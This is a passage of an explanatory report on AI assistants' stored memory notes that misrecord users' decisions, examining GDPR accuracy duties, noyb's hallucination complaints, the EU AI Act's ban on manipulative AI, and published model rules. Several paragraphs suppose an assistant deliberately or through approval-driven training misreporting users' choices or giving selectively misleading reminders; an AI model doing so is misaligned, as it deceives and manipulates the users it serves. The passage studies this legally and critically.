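Exact quotations also contain more personal data than summaries. A user's explanation for staying might mention an illness or a partner's debts, and people in Xu and colleagues' survey had often shared things they didn't want an AI to keep. As a compromise, the assistant could store only the sentence that states the decision, with a link to the chat, and delete both when the user deletes the chat. The notes would then hold little extra personal data, and the user could check the context as long as they kept the chat.

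### Data protection law

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. They must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected and incomplete data completed. Neither rule requires intent to mislead, so both can cover an honest error in an assistant's notes.

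Whether a user can have a false note corrected may depend on its wording. According to guidance from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, companies must correct factual errors but don't have to change a third party's opinion, and can instead add the person's disagreement to the record. "User accepted the job" is a factual error, while "User is drawn to living abroad" looks more like an opinion. However, the guidance refers to the opinions of people such as witnesses, and a company might not be able to treat its own software's guess the same way. If a note records the user's interest but omits the decision, the user could ask the company to add it.

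The law is less clear when the note is correct and only the reply is wrong. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Meyerdierks and Jansen (2026) think a false statement that a model makes up about someone may be personal data, depending on whether it appears factual or fictional. A reminder about a user's own decision would normally appear factual.

As of late November 2026, regulators had not decided the best-known complaint about such an error. Fortune (2025) reported that a Norwegian man asked ChatGPT who he was, and it falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons. The digital-rights group noyb filed a complaint with Norway's regulator in March 2025, and the case later moved to Ireland. An earlier noyb complaint, from April 2024, concerned a wrong date of birth, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

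noyb's *AI hallucinations* argues that the man can't be sure the false claim is gone unless OpenAI retrains the whole model. Stored notes should be easier to put right, because they are separate from the model and the company can edit them.

Regulators have acted against chatbots on grounds other than accuracy. In November 2026, Belgium's Autorité de protection des données ordered a chatbot company to change how it used sensitive conversations for training and what it told users about this. The company has four months to comply or face penalties of up to €2,000 a day. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many large technology companies, reviewed five years of its work on AI in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026). The report's observations on the technology have headings for transparency, legal basis, the right to object and data minimisation, but none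 for accuracy.

### The ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI practices since February 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains the conditions, drawing on guidelines from the European Commission, which Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* notes are not binding:

- A company puts an AI system on the market or into service, or someone uses it.
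- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques have the aim or the effect of substantially distorting people's behaviour, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

All four conditions must hold, and there must be a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. The ban can apply even if the company did not intend to distort anyone's behaviour, because having that effect is enough. However, under the guidelines, misleading output caused by a model's hallucinations is not a prohibited practice if the provider has told users that this can happen, so an accidental misreport would probably fall outside the ban.

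A company that deliberately misstated users' choices to sell them something would be a much clearer case, but the misstatements would still have to cause significant harm. Under the guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on how severe, lasting and reversible it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether its effects accumulate. Moving abroad because of a false reminder could seriously harm someone, but it would be difficult to prove that the reminder caused the move, especially if the user now sincerely wanted to go.

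It is less clear how the ban would apply if training on users' approval taught an assistant to misreport their choices without anyone planning it. The company would have no intention to deceive, but it would be hard to call a consistent bias towards profitable errors a hallucination. Even if the ban did not apply, the practice could still break other laws, including the GDPR, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out. The GDPR also requires companies to use personal data fairly, which rules out misleading uses. This requirement might cover selective reminders such as "you loved the city", even though they contain no false statement.

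### What developers tell their models to do

Developers' published rules go further than the law in some respects. According to Dash and colleagues, OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT's memory exclude short-lived facts, trivial details and, unless the user asks, sensitive information. A temptation that lasted half an hour is arguably a short-lived fact, so ChatGPT shouldn't store it. But such rules don't always work. GPT-4o judged that 7% of the memories in the study contained data that the GDPR treats as especially sensitive, most often about health.

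The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 contain more general rules about what models say. Under both, models must not manipulate users or deliberately create a false impression with technically true statements. The second rule would prohibit mentioning the city in order to hide the decision.

An assistant that repeats a wrong note in good faith does not break these rules against deception. But under both documents, models should also express uncertainty when they have reason to doubt something. So an assistant that has only an undated summary of the evening should ask the user what they decided instead of saying they were leaning towards going.
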